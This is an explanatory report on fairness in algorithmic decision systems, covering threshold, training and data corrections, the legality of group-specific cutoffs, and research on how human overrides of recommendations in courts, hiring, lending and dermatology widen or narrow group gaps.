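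The correction needs outcomes from an earlier period. The researchers ranked the people in each group by score. For each person, they calculated the share of the group's people in need that the program would reach if it served everyone down to that point in the list. They combined the groups, sorted everyone by that share and took as many people as there were places. This gave the number of places for each group, which they applied to a later period that was not in the model's training data.

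In Johnson County, the shares of Black and White people reached became nearly equal. In all four settings, precision, the share of selected people who had the predicted outcome, changed by less than 1 percentage point, or fewer than five people on a list of 500.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that little accuracy was lost because places were scarce. The San Salvador program selected about 3% of students. When the threshold is that high, people just below it are almost as likely to need help as people just above it, so exchanging one for another makes little difference to accuracy. In the worked example, each exchange replaced someone who scored 0.8 with someone in group B who scored 0.5, which meant reaching 0.3 fewer people in need on average. If the person in group B had scored 0.78, the loss would have been only 0.02.

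They expect larger losses of accuracy when a program selects more people, or when the data are much worse at predicting need for one group. The Broward County rules, which jailed 30% of defendants, meet the first condition. But the two studies also used different outcomes and measures, so they don't prove this explanation. Four programs are also too few to show how common negligible losses are.

### Changing the thresholds

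An organization can act on the data, the training or the thresholds. Interviewed by Livingston (2026) in *Q&A*, the Penn State researcher Jing Tian divides decision systems into much the same layers and argues that organizations should look for the source of a problem in each.

Changing thresholds is the simplest way to narrow a gap because it works on a finished model, including one from an outside company. But the organization needs to know each person's group when it makes the decision. If it wants to equalize error rates, it also needs reliable outcome data for each group, which a court or a bank has only for the people it released or lent to.

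Setting thresholds to narrow a gap can widen it instead when the original gap is small. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a free threshold-setting tool to models for criminal justice, lending, health care and other fields. The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and field where selection rates differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where they differed by less than 5 points.

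The five failures with large gaps all reversed after one of two checks, setting a minimum group size or choosing the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. This suggests that the tool was often fitting thresholds to chance differences, which is more likely with small groups. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues also tried choosing the best model separately for each group. This did less to close the gap for Hispanic people, who made up only 11% of the population, probably because the chosen model had looked better on that small group than it really was.

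Overlapping groups make the problem harder. Separate thresholds by race and by sex can still leave Black women with worse error rates, so an organization may need a threshold for each combination of race and sex. Each threshold is then set using data from fewer people.

Some threshold methods also make some decisions at random. To hit the required rates exactly, the tool that Narla tested sometimes chooses at random between two thresholds. Its results changed from run to run until Narla fixed the setting that controls the random draw. An applicant denied a loan by chance might reasonably object, especially if someone in the same group with the same score gets one.

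Thresholds that work at launch may stop working when the model or the applicants change. Narla recommends continuous monitoring for this reason, and Tian compares fairness to cybersecurity, which no company can ensure with a single inspection.

### Changing the training

Developers can also build the constraint into the model. Ordinary training looks for the formula with the smallest prediction error. A fairness penalty changes the goal to

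prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. If λ is zero, training ignores the gap, and as λ grows, training accepts more error in exchange for a smaller gap. This requires access to the training process, which a hospital or employer that buys its software may not have. It also requires group membership in the training data, though the finished model may not need it for new cases.

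*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) varied the penalty λ on four standard datasets covering income, reoffending, medical care and credit. Accuracy stayed fairly stable with small and moderate penalties and fell visibly with large ones. The results were erratic on the German credit data, which include only 1,000 people. Removing the first part of a gap therefore seems to reduce accuracy less than removing the last part, and an organization that insists on exact equality may lose most of that accuracy closing the final few points.

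Results for hospital models are less encouraging. In a large study of clinical predictions, Pfohl (2020) reports that fairness penalties made the models perform worse and introduced differences in calibration between groups. Those differences matter whenever a doctor reads the score. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) found that such techniques can reduce performance for everyone when the model predicts deaths in hospital, long stays or readmissions.

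### Changing the data

Better data can improve accuracy and fairness together, as in the last row of the worked example. The most extensive evidence comes from property tax, where officials estimate what each home is worth. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26 million home sales in 2,844 US counties and found that in almost all of them, owners of cheaper homes paid tax on a larger share of their home's value than owners of expensive ones.

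Much of this comes from having too little information about each case. An official who knows only the size and age of a house will guess a price close to the average for such houses, which is too high for a run-down one and too low for a luxurious one. Similarly, some people in group B in the worked example had a middling score of 0.5 because the agency knew too little to tell them apart.

For 2,059 counties, Smith and colleagues trained one model with three property features and another with every feature available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In a second test, they added census information about neighborhoods, excluding race and ethnicity, to officials' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of them.

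Existing valuations were poor, which left plenty of room for improvement. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where officials already have good models. They also measure fairness by comparing each valuation with the sale price, so a perfectly accurate valuation would be perfectly fair. When groups have different base rates, perfectly accurate predictions would produce unequal selection rates, so the result is little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by equalizing those rates.

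More accurate data can increase unfairness if the corrections mostly help people who were already better off. In Cook County, Illinois, homeowners can appeal a property tax valuation that is too high, and owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals make the valuations more accurate overall, but they shift more of the tax onto people with cheaper homes.

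Reweighting or resampling existing records is cheaper than collecting new information, but it can make groups look equal when they are not. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

### Equality that helps nobody

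A gap also closes if the better-served group does worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and objects that it harms one group without directly benefiting the other. In the worked example, the agency could keep group B's 100 places and cut group A's from 300 to 156. The program would then reach 25% of the people in need in each group, but it would leave 144 places empty and help 115 fewer people in need.

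Software that only minimizes a gap in accuracy may do so by making predictions worse for the better-served group, even though no agency would do this knowingly. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that replacing some of a model's predictions for that group with coin tosses would reduce the gap. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in one group and 80% in the other. Tossing a coin for a quarter of the first group would lower its accuracy to 80%, and the model would pass a test of equal accuracy.

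The objection is strongest in diagnosis, where reading one patient's scan less accurately doesn't help another patient. It is weaker when places are limited, because a place that one person loses can go to someone else. Under the equal-shares list in the worked example, 58 people in need in group A lose help and 36 in group B gain it. People will disagree about whether that is worth doing.

The alternative is to raise the worse-served group to the other group's level. With the original data, the agency could reach 48% of the people in need in both groups by adding about 147 places for group B. With the better data, it would need 92. An organization can detect levelling down by reporting each group's results, as well as the gap, before and after a change.

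### Accuracy against a biased label

All of these accuracy losses are measured against the recorded outcome, so they may not be real losses if that outcome is a poor proxy. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the model trained on illness captured less of the patients' future cost than the model trained on cost, but more of their illness.

In the worked example, equal shares moved 73 places from people in group A with an 80% chance of recorded need to people in group B with a 50% chance. Suppose the records are complete for group A but miss three in every eight cases of need among the people in group B who gained a place. Their true chance of need is then also 80%, and the equal-shares list reaches as many people in need as the original. If the records miss more than that, the equal-shares list reaches more people in need, even though it looks less accurate when checked against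 the records.

An organization can't dismiss every estimated loss by attributing it to a biased label, because the bias can also make the estimate too low. The Broward County estimates use arrests for violent crime. If police there arrested Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, the real loss from the constraints would be smaller than estimated. If they arrested Black people less readily, as Fogliato and colleagues found for violent offenses in 16 states, the real loss would be larger.

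A fairness constraint is a crude way to correct a flawed label, because equalizing rates of arrest or recorded need does not identify which records are wrong. If a better label exists, it makes sense to switch to it first and then measure the remaining gap.

### Whether group-specific thresholds are legal

In the United States, setting different thresholds by race is unlawful, or very likely unlawful, in hiring, lending and bail. Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on "employment related tests" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) discusses whether a machine learning model counts as such a test. Even if it doesn't, Title VII's general ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex remains an obstacle. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act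 imposes a similar ban on lenders.

Courts and other public bodies must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, under which judges rarely accept the use of race. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions made such use even harder to justify. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, notes that the ruling did not consider employment law and still allows remedies for specific past discrimination. A general effort to equalize error rates would probably not qualify as such a remedy.

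The rules on sex are somewhat looser. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider COMPAS scores that took gender into account, because including gender made the scores more accurate. Doctors routinely use different cutoffs for men and women in blood tests such as hemoglobin, where healthy levels differ.

US law leaves more room to change the data or the model. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that an organization that removes an unnecessary barrier is not discriminating, because it isn't preferring one group when it decides about individuals. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing how they differed by race. It is therefore safer to compare designs before using any on real applicants. The legality of a fairness penalty in training is less certain, because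 the developer uses race to shape the model, even though the model then applies one rule to everyone.

Disparate-impact doctrine has given organizations a reason to look for such designs. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking system that harms a protected group is unlawful unless it serves an important interest and no less discriminatory design exists, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). The federal government has largely stopped supporting the doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for programs that receive federal money. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the employment guidelines, and a second opinion concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact.

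These opinions do not bind the courts, and the law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* advises employers to keep monitoring their results for disparate impact. Banks and colleagues (2026), in an essay for the *Stanford Law Review Online*, want to strengthen disparate impact doctrine because AI will often reproduce racial disparities without anyone intending it. For now, a US employer faces a clear legal risk in using different cutoffs for different races, and a smaller but real one in ignoring a fairer design that works just as well.

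Such thresholds are probably also unlawful in most hiring and lending in the European Union. EU equality directives forbid less favorable treatment because of sex or ethnic origin, with a limited exception for "positive action" to make up for disadvantages. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice allowed an employer to prefer women among equally qualified candidates if it considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that gave posts to less qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex. A lower threshold for one group looks more like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, unless the employer can show that the scores understate that group's ability. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when their risks differed.

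The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. This may make it easier for an EU bank or employer to measure a gap, but the Act does not authorize it to apply a different cutoff to each group.

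## How a person's response to a recommendation narrows or widens a gap

A fairness constraint changes what the system recommends, but the person who reads the recommendation can still override it. Overrides can narrow or widen the gap that the system leaves, depending on how often the person overrides each kind of recommendation in each group.

### The arithmetic of overrides

For each group, let *r* be the share of people whom the system recommends for the adverse decision, such as jail or rejection. Let *u* be the share of those recommendations that the person reverses, and *v* the share of lenient recommendations that the person reverses. Then

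adverse decision rate = *r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*v*

The first term covers harsh recommendations that stand, and the second covers lenient ones that the person turns into harsh decisions. In this invented example, a system recommends jail for 40% of group A and 30% of group B:

| Judges' overrides | Group A jailed | Group B jailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Equal: *u* = 20% and *v* = 10% in both groups | 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 38% | 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31% | 7 points |
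| Unequal: *u* = 10%, *v* = 15% in A; *u* = 30%, *v* = 5% in B | 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 45% | 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 24.5% | 20.5 points |

With 1,000 people in each group, the judges make 270 overrides in the second row and 255 in the third. A court that tracked only the number of overrides would hardly notice the difference, although the gap is almost three times as large.

When the override rates are the same in both groups, the final gap is the system's gap multiplied by 1 − *u* − *v*, here 10 × 0.7 = 7. This holds whatever the reason for the overrides, so random overrides also narrow the gap, and a judge who decided every case by tossing a coin would close it.

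Random overrides also add errors. Suppose 80% of the system's recommendations of each kind are correct in both groups, so it makes 400 errors in 2,000 cases. If the judges in the second row choose their 270 overrides at random, they fix about 54 errors and create 216 new ones, for a total of 562. The gap falls by 3 points but the decisions are much worse, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that the judges have made decisions more accurate.

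### Following advice too readily or too rarely

Automation bias lowers both *u* and *v*. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. If people followed every recommendation, the final gap would equal the system's, which could be larger or smaller than the gap they would produce alone.

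*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, measures errors of commission by asking people for a judgment, showing them wrong advice, and counting how many abandon a correct answer. It also cites a review in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%. At that rate, doctors who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 on their own would misjudge about 25 if given wrong advice.

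*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether someone would reoffend. All four studies that found none tested experts on tasks like those in their own work. Other studies under such conditions did find automation bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Online workers who are paid per task have a reason to hurry, so experiments with them may exaggerate how readily professionals accept advice.

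Working conditions also affect how much people over-rely on recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance. It also reports that having to answer to others reduces overreliance, which could make elected judges less prone to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

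People can also distrust algorithms and override good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They tend to forgive another person's mistake more easily than an algorithm's. But not everyone starts out distrusting algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

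Distrust raises *u* and *v*. If people override recommendations at equal rates in both groups, distrust narrows the gap, as in the second row of the table. If they replace the advice with their own judgment, the final gap moves toward the one they would have produced without the advice.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following a recommendation more often when it fits one's view of a person's group. It makes *u* and *v* differ between groups, as in the third row of the table, so it can widen a gap even when the system treats the groups equally. If the system recommended jail for 35% of both groups, about 41% of group A and 28% of group B would still go to jail under the override rates in that row.

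In an experiment in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to judge teachers and gave them a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from the algorithm, so the researchers found no automation bias.

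In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did so to a similar degree whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm, which suggests that the problem lies in how people use advice of any kind. Dutch civil servants in a later version did not show this selective adherence. That version took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

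### Paying less attention to a better system

A person may also stop checking because the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this with a recruiter who can either rely on the software or examine the candidate properly, which reduces the recruiter's payoff by *C*. A correct decision is worth 1, and the model assumes that a proper examination always reveals the right answer. The recruiter's payoff from checking is therefore 1 − *C*, and the expected payoff from relying on the software is the probability that it is right.

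Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the software has a 75% chance of being right in each case, checking is worth 0.80 and relying on the software is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If the software has an 85% chance of being right, relying on it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of cases wrong, which is more than with the less accurate software.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math, so each had a correct answer. Each recruiter was randomly given a system that was 100%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no system at all, and those with a system knew how accurate it was.

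Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system and followed the advice less often. They were also significantly more accurate on a 10-point scale that combined the interview decision with their confidence, but the difference was not significant for the decision alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without a system, 75% with the weaker system and 74% with the better one. The better system alone was right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who had it would have been right more often if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their system, for example that it had performed "very well" or "well" in the past, which may have caused part of the effect.

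The evidence that a better system reduces recruiters' effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes their decisions worse. Dell'Acqua did not compare groups of applicants, but lower effort could plausibly affect a gap between groups. An upgrade might make a system more accurate overall but leave it unreliable for a small group. If recruiters then check its recommendations less, the remaining errors will fall mostly on that group.

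### An early experiment on pretrial risk

In an early study, *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) showed that people can respond to the same score differently depending on a defendant's race. They trained a risk model, without race or gender as inputs, on records of felony defendants whom US courts had released before trial. The model was well calibrated and about as accurate as COMPAS.

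They then recruited 554 people online. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants, including race, and estimated the chance that each one would be arrested or miss court, with a bonus for accuracy. A random part of the group also saw the model's score. Because both parts judged the same pool of 500 defendants, Green and Chen could calculate the score's influence on each estimate:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

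If people estimated a 30% risk without the score, the score was 50%, and people who saw it estimated 44%, the influence would be 14 / 20 = 0.7.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was almost the same for Black and White defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants. Participants also departed from the score in different directions:

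| Estimate compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

This resembles the unequal overrides in the jail example, with people more willing to add risk for one group and to remove it for the other. After Green and Chen accounted for criminal record and type of offense, race still had an effect on influence but no significant effect on the departures. Participants raised their estimates for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among Black defendants. The model had already used those facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

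The absolute difference was modest. When the score was higher than the estimates people made without it, it raised average estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was when Green and Chen analyzed each estimate separately. If an estimate above 50% counts as a flag, the score reduced the overall false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, and the rate fell for both races. Among people who saw the score, it was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for White defendants.

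The participants were not judges, and they estimated risk without deciding whether to release anyone. Green and Chen's follow-up, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), had 2,140 lay participants make the decisions themselves. Seeing a risk score made them more sensitive to increases in risk when they decided whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. So a score can widen a gap even if it doesn't change anyone's view of a defendant, because it can lead people to give risk more weight relative to other concerns, such as the harm of jailing someone.

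### Hiding a person's group from the algorithm

Developers often leave race or sex out of an algorithm to make it fairer. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, use a formal model to show that this can make outcomes less fair when a biased person makes the final decision. In their model, the decision maker starts with beliefs about how each group performs, updates them after seeing the algorithm's prediction, and then decides.

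Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job with identical résumés. The men have a 60% chance of doing well and the women have a 56% chance, perhaps because of something the résumés leave out. The manager wrongly believes the gap is 20 points.

1. **The algorithm uses sex.** It predicts 60% for each man and 56% for each woman. A manager who trusts the algorithm and knows that it has taken sex into account has no reason to adjust the figures. The mistaken belief drops out, and the gap is 4 points.
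2. **The algorithm does not use sex.** It predicts 58% for everybody, the average of the two groups. The manager can still see who is a woman, and assumes that the average conceals a 20-point difference. The manager therefore reads 58% as 68% for a man and 48% for a woman.
3. **The manager decides.** If the job requires at least a 50% chance of doing well, the manager hires both men and women in the first case, and only men in the second.

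| | Gap if the algorithm decides alone | Gap in the manager's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm uses sex | 4 points | 4 points |
| Algorithm does not use sex | 0 points | 20 points |

An audit of the algorithm alone would favor the version without sex, which leads to the larger gap once a manager is involved.

The result depends on why the manager is biased. Better information can correct a false belief, but it will not help if the manager prefers to hire men. The manager also has to understand what the prediction already accounts for. If the manager subtracts 20 points for women from a prediction that already accounts for sex, the gap becomes 24 points, and hiding sex would have been slightly better. Green and Chen's participants made this kind of mistake with criminal records, so managers could realistically make it too.

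Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess also ran a lab experiment in which 1,241 people made 14,248 guesses with help from an algorithm. Predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average disparity between men and women in people's decisions. The pattern was different in a balanced sample, and the researchers called the results preliminary. In a 2025 talk on the same work, Gillis said that leaving out protected characteristics "can have unintended consequences for fairness". The experiment supports testing a system both with and without protected characteristics on the people who will use it, but not a general rule that algorithms should use race or sex.

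### What real correction requires

An override corrects an error only if the recommendation was wrong. If both kinds of error count equally, overrides reduce errors only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. For every group to benefit, this has to be true within each group, because good overrides in one group don't reduce errors in another.

The jail example with equal override rates shows how little the final gap reveals about this. In every row below except the first, the judges make the same number of overrides of each kind, and jail 38% of group A and 31% of group B:

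| Where the overrides fall | Gap in jail rates | Errors in group A | Errors in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 10 points | 200 | 200 |
| At random in both groups | 7 points | 284 | 278 |
| On the system's errors in both groups | 7 points | 60 | 70 |
| At random in A, on the system's errors in B | 7 points | 284 | 70 |

In the last row, the gap in jail rates has narrowed while the gap in errors has grown from zero to more than 21 percentage points. Correct overrides can also widen a gap in jail rates, for instance if the system had mostly missed dangerous people in group A.

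Finding the system's errors is difficult. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, more confident participants did worse, and participants' ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate or fair it had been in the cases they saw. Among those who described their strategy, the 10 who followed the score completely did best, and the 9 who ignored it did worst. Judges and doctors may do better when they have relevant information that the system lacks, such as a symptom missing from the record.

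A court can check only some of this from its own records, because they lack outcomes for people whom judges jailed against the system's advice. If judges override the advice this way more often in one group, the court will have the most trouble detecting its mistakes in the group they harm most.

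## Whether people correct biased advice in hiring, lending and medicine

Unlike courts, researchers who run experiments control the advice and sometimes know whether an override was right. They have tested recruiters, bankers, doctors and teachers, and a Danish job portal has recorded for more than two years what its recruiters did with recommendations. The results conflict. In one experiment people copied a biased assistant almost exactly, while in another most professionals gave the advice little weight. On the job portal, the recruiters' final lists were more balanced than the recommendations.

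### Screening résumés with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen résumés for 16 jobs, and had usable data from 528. Each screen showed five candidates, and participants had four minutes to choose three to interview. Names and student clubs made clear that two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

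Participants first chose without help, and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the assistant. They set the moderate level by measuring how often three real language models favored White candidates, and they also tested the same bias in reverse. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, the results were:

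| Recommendations | How often the advice favored White candidates | How often people chose two White candidates and one other |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favor White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favor White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favor other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favor other candidates | 0% | 9% |

If 90% of lists contain two White candidates, about 95% of White candidates get an interview, compared with 55% of equally qualified candidates from the other group. The ratio is 0.58, far below four-fifths. Even the moderate bias, based on real models, gives a ratio of 0.71.

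However, participants had little reason to resist the advice. The four candidates were equally good, so following it did not mean choosing a weaker one. The bias was also hard to notice, because each person saw only one severely biased screen. Even a fair assistant that recommended two of the four at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time. The experiment is good evidence that biased advice can determine who is chosen when candidates are similar, as they often are in a first pass through applications. It is weaker evidence that recruiters would reject a clearly better candidate on a system's recommendation.

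People who had a low opinion of the assistant had only limited protection against its bias. Even among those who called its recommendations poor, severely biased advice against White candidates made people about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a mostly White list for high-status jobs. People's opinions of the advice may partly reflect how much they relied on it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also tended to find it more helpful.

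Most of the participants were not experienced recruiters, and they received a flat fee whatever they chose. All the candidates had men's names. Wilson and colleagues excluded about a third of the 2,300 screenings, either because the participant chose the unqualified candidate or because an error caused the recommendations to appear in the wrong proportions.

### Professionals choosing workers and borrowers

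The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to represent work. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, which represented a loan.

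The researchers trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality as inputs, and a "fair" version left them out. The generic version strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group decided alone, one had the fair system and one had the generic system. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, such as two plus signs for being a man and two minus signs for being a woman.

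Two official summaries describe the results differently, but the paper supports both. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so it is as if they followed the advice in one choice in ten and chose at random in the rest. The rate was about the same for both systems.

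Even this small influence changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favored women over similar men. With the fair system this difference disappeared, and with the generic system it reversed. Suppose people choose the woman in 53% of mixed pairs when deciding alone, then defer in one pair in ten to a system that always recommends the man. They will now choose the woman in 0.9 × 53% = 47.7% of pairs, even though most of their choices stay the same.

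The fair system did not remove the preference for German applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode it in favor of the kinds of people they preferred, and followed the generic system more often when its recommendations matched their preferences, which would be a form of selective adherence. But in their results, people's stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair system, the generic system or no system. A simpler explanation is that people mostly chose as they would have anyway, and that whichever system they had influenced them slightly.

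Most professionals would have earned more by following either system completely. The generic system was also more accurate, at 91% compared with 85% for hiring, although the researchers did not check this on separate data. Someone paid by results therefore had a reason to accept discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

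Adding up numbers for five minutes is a weak proxy for doing a job, and returning money in a game is not the same as repaying a bank. The "fair" system was also fair only in that it ignored gender and nationality. It still used income and age, which may differ between men and women.

### Recruiters on a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied real recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The company's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has given them a list of 100 candidates for each job. Recruiters can check this list before searching by hand, or skip it and only search.

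The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025, with about 1.35 million contacts. For each month, it divides the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and anything lower means men were more likely to be selected.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The system's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
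| Contacted from the list by recruiters who checked it | 0.79 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted through manual search after checking the list | 0.88 |
| All contacts by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who checked the list chose a group from it that was more balanced than the system's top picks. They then found an even more balanced group through their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the system work better together than either does alone.

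Recruiters did this without seeing names, photos or gender, so they could not count the women on a list and add more. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have wanted variety, perhaps unconsciously. Alternatively, both the search engine and the recommender may have brought up many men who were a poor fit, whom recruiters ruled out on closer reading. Even among recruiters who skipped the recommendations, the ratio rose from 0.69 for the candidates they viewed to 0.81 for those they contacted.

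The evidence that checking the list improved the final result is weaker. Recruiters decided for each job whether to use it, often on the basis of the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The gain was 0.04, from 0.81 to 0.85. (The paper's text puts it at 0.063, but that is the gain for the manual searches alone.)

The two sets of jobs seem to have differed before recruiters did anything. The system's 100 recommended candidates had an average ratio of 0.66 for jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.64 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.61 for jobs where they skipped it. This difference of about 0.05 is as large as the gain that the paper attributes to combining people and AI, so the kind of job could explain most or all of that gain.

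The measure adds to this problem because it compares the people recruiters contacted with everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications. A busy month for construction jobs would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every qualified person alike. Many people's gender also had to be inferred from their first names. Jobindex records who replied with interest but not who got the jobs, and more balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies.

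### Skin disease on light and dark skin

In medicine, a gap between groups can widen even when the advice is equally good for both. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians, and some trainees and other doctors for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. The doctors saw photos from a set of 364, covering 46 skin diseases, and gave up to three diagnoses for each photo. An AI system then suggested a disease, and the doctors could ignore the suggestion, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

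The researchers built the system to work about equally well on all skin tones. For the eight main diseases, it was right on 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin. Some doctors instead received an artificially improved version that was right on 82% of images of dark skin and 84% of images of light skin.

Without help, dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses in 38% of cases and primary-care physicians in 19%. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin, although the difference was not statistically significant for dermatologists. For the eight main diseases, suggestions from the ordinary system raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians.

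But the system's suggestions also widened the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by five points. This can happen even when patients in both groups benefit. Suppose that, for every 100 images of each skin tone, the doctor is wrong and the system is right on 50. If doctors accept the correct suggestion for 15 of those images on light skin but only 10 on dark skin, accuracy rises by 15 points for light skin and 10 points for dark skin, so the gap grows by five points.

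Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they have more trouble judging a suggestion. They also found that primary-care physicians with mostly or only White patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. This fits their explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The researchers found no significant widening of the gap among dermatologists, but that alone does not establish that dermatologists and primary-care physicians responded differently. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, counting all of a doctor's diagnoses, the change in the gap was eight points more favorable for dermatologists. For the leading diagnosis, the difference was only four points, which could easily be due to chance.

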